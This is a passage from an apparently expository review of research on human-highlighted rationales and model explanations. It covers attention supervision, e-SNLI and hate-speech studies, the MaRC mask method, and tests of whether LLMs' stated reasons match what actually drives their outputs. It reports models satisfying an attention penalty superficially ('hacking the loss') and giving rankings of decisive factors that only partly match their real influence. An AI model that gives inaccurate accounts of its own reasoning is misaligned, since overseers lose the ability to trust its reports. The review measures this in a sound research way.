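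| Test texts | No highlights | Top-layer attention guided | Attention in all layers forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Guidance helped a little on every new source, mainly because fewer runs did badly. But it hardly changed which words the model used. Ferreira and colleagues scored how highly different methods ranked the highlighted words, where a random ranking scores 50. On SST, guidance raised the score from 35.6 to 78.6 when words were ranked by top-layer attention, but only from 57.5 to 57.8 when they were ranked by DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model.

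They call this hacking the loss. The model can satisfy the penalty by rearranging the weights in its top layer, while the lower layers keep processing the same words. Forcing the match through all the layers did change the model's evidence (the DecompX score reached 81.3), but this model did worse on every test set. They conclude that relying more on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the gains on new text.

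An algorithm, not an annotator, chose the SST highlights, so the experiment is less conclusive about human highlights than it looks. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one model and one task, though they think results are unlikely to differ on other tasks.

Results on sentence pairs are less encouraging. *REFER* (2023) reports on a system that selects its own evidence, with and without training on e-SNLI highlights. With that training, the overlap between its selections and the human ones rose from 0.25 to 0.79. Its sufficiency score improved from 0.205 to 0.059 (in ERASER's convention, where lower is better), and its comprehensiveness improved from 0.243 to 0.329. Yet accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 1.0 points on five of the six test sets and rose by 2 points on the sixth. One of the five was HANS, which is designed to expose models that judge a pair by how many words the two sentences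 share. Accuracy on HANS should have risen if the highlights had cured that shortcut, but it fell from 67.1 to 66.1 percent.

Kamp and colleagues' gain for BERT on unfamiliar argument topics is a better result.

Eilertsen and colleagues did the same for hate speech in English and Portuguese. They penalised the difference between the human highlights and the weights of a single attention head (one of 144 in BERT), and only for offensive or hateful posts. When they raised the strength of the penalty from 0 to 100 for the English posts, the overlap between attention and highlights rose from 0.12 to 0.68, while the classification score stayed about the same.

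The penalty didn't reduce the shortcut with identity terms either. One fairness measure, how well a model separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention a social group, stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at every strength of the penalty. At the strength the researchers preferred, removing the words with the highest attention lowered confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT model, so those words were no more necessary than before. They were more sufficient, though. Ferreira and colleagues argue that guiding one component leaves the rest of the model free to use whatever it used before, and the results fit that. Eilertsen and colleagues didn't test their models on texts from new sources, where the training could have helped most.

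One example from Eilertsen and colleagues makes it less clear that closer agreement with annotators is desirable. The writer of a post tells someone to go back to where they came from, and denies hating all immigrants. The ordinary model gave most attention to "you", "go" and "back", while the trained one gave most to "hate" and "all", as the annotators had. They count this as progress, but the hostility is in the order to go back.

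### Overlap without training on highlights

Other work suggests that ordinary training already leads models to some of the words people mark. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents MaRC, the method that selected passages in the legal study. MaRC adjusts a mask over the text until an already trained classifier predicts the label with high confidence from the visible words but not from the hidden ones. The optimization also rewards small selections and connected passages. Brinner and Zarrieß report state-of-the-art results in extracting paragraph-length evidence without training a model for that purpose.

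If the classifier had relied mainly on odd cues, this kind of search should have found them. But the preference for connected passages weakens this evidence, because it makes any selection look more like something a person would mark. MaRC's passages also scored well on extraction but were not useful to the lawyer in that study.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared human highlights with evidence from five language models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios; in the last, a model infers a person's medical profession from a short biography. The researchers asked each model which words justified the correct label. For the three open models, they also calculated word importance from attention and from gradients, which measure how sensitive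 the output is to each word.

GPT-4 Turbo's answers overlapped most with the human highlights when the prompt said how many words to name. Its F1 scores were then 53 on e-SNLI, 43 on FEVER and 61 on MedicalBios, compared with 27, 34 and 22 for random words. Some errors were basic, as in an example where the premise says that five children are playing soccer and the hypothesis says that ten are. People marked "five" and "ten", GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", and Llama 3 named "children" and "playing".

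The open models did little better than guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER at first, so Fayyaz and colleagues trained them further on each task. On FEVER, the words with the highest gradient scores matched the human highlights more closely as accuracy rose (correlations of 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the model). A model that gets better at a task seems to depend more on the words people consider important. The words the models named when asked showed no such trend. On e-SNLI, the overlap between the words Llama 3 named and the human highlights fell from 43 to 30.

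Next, the researchers hid words and counted how often the prediction changed. Hiding the human highlights tests whether they are necessary for the prediction, and Carton and colleagues had run a similar test on RoBERTa. The table gives the range across the three open models after the extra training.

| Words hidden | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 50–51% | 14–19% | 14–22% |
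| Named by the model | 16–33% | 7–11% | 9–16% |
| Highest gradient scores (Input×Gradient) | 41–46% | 11–14% | 17–19% |
| Random words | 27–28% | 5–9% | 1–5% |
| All words | 57–81% | 19–30% | 73–85% |

On e-SNLI and FEVER, hiding the human highlight changed 61 to 87 percent as many predictions as hiding the whole text, which is hard to reconcile with the models mostly using other evidence. The words people marked affected the predictions more than the words the models named. Part of that difference arose because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text. Fayyaz and colleagues write that the automatic methods "consistently underperform" human highlights. This is slightly too strong, because for Mistral, two gradient methods did better than the human highlights on MedicalBios and one did equally well on e-SNLI.

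The MedicalBios results better fit the hypothesis that models use different evidence than people. Hiding the highlights changed 41 to 50 percent of predictions before the extra training, but only 14 to 22 percent afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues think the models had learned additional cues from the training set and could use them when the marked words were missing. Those cues aren't necessarily shortcuts. A surgeon's biography contains plenty of evidence besides "surgical training", and no other small set of words was much more necessary than the highlights. The sample is also small, since MedicalBios has highlights for only 100 biographies.

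Without the extra training, the test did not work on the other two datasets. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 predicted "entailment" for more than 80 percent of the e-SNLI pairs, and hiding every word changed fewer than 2 percent of Mistral's and Llama 2's predictions. Anyone repeating the experiment on a newer model would first have to check that the model can do the task.

### The factors a model names

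Asking a model for its reasons is the most convenient way to find out what evidence it used. In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues tested how reliable newer models' answers are. Four of their eight models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In one task, a model received 18 facts about each client and matched the client to one of 13 financial advisers. In another, it received three or four risky passages from eight categories and rated the prompt's risk from 1 to 5. For each decision, the model ranked the three most influential factors from a fixed list. Its instructions were to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome, and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome.

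The researchers then scored each factor using three runs on altered inputs. They measured necessity by how often the decision changed and sufficiency by how often it stayed the same. They then compared the order of the scores with the order the model had stated.

| | Adviser matching | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
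| An unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest named one, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| The same, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated order is better than chance but not dependable, and its reliability varied a lot between models. In the risk task, the correlation for necessity was 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.01 for Haiku 4.5.

The high rates of stronger unnamed factors in the adviser task are probably due in part to chance. For each client, the highest of 15 unnamed scores is compared with the lowest of three named ones, and with only three runs per score, some unnamed factor is likely to score high by luck. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that the number of alternatives explains part of the difference between the tasks. They also found that the three named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed ones. The named set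 is therefore about as influential as any three factors could be expected to be, even if it leaves out a strong one.

Pawar and colleagues report a "salience gap" between the facts models name and the facts that influence them. In the adviser task, the facts that models named most often were also the most influential, with correlations of 0.90 for necessity and 0.81 for sufficiency. In the risk task, these fell to 0.69 and 0.50. Models named an attempted jailbreak (an effort to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other category when it was present, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. The researchers suggest that models tend to name the category that seems most serious. If so, the models resemble annotators who mark the most striking words. With only eight categories, though, a change in one can shift a correlation a lot.

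More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors. In the adviser task, the share of answers that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25 to 3 percent. More reasoning did not steadily improve the order in which the model put the factors.

All the authors work at the bank BNY, and all the clients, advisers and prompts are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the requests and risky passages for the second task. The researchers can't release the exact records, partly because they built them from the bank's proprietary schemas, so others can't rerun the experiment on the same data. A one-point change in the risk rating counted as a changed decision. Since no person marked the decisive factors in these cases, the study can't show whether the models' stated reasons are closer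 to what people would say than to what changed the models' decisions.
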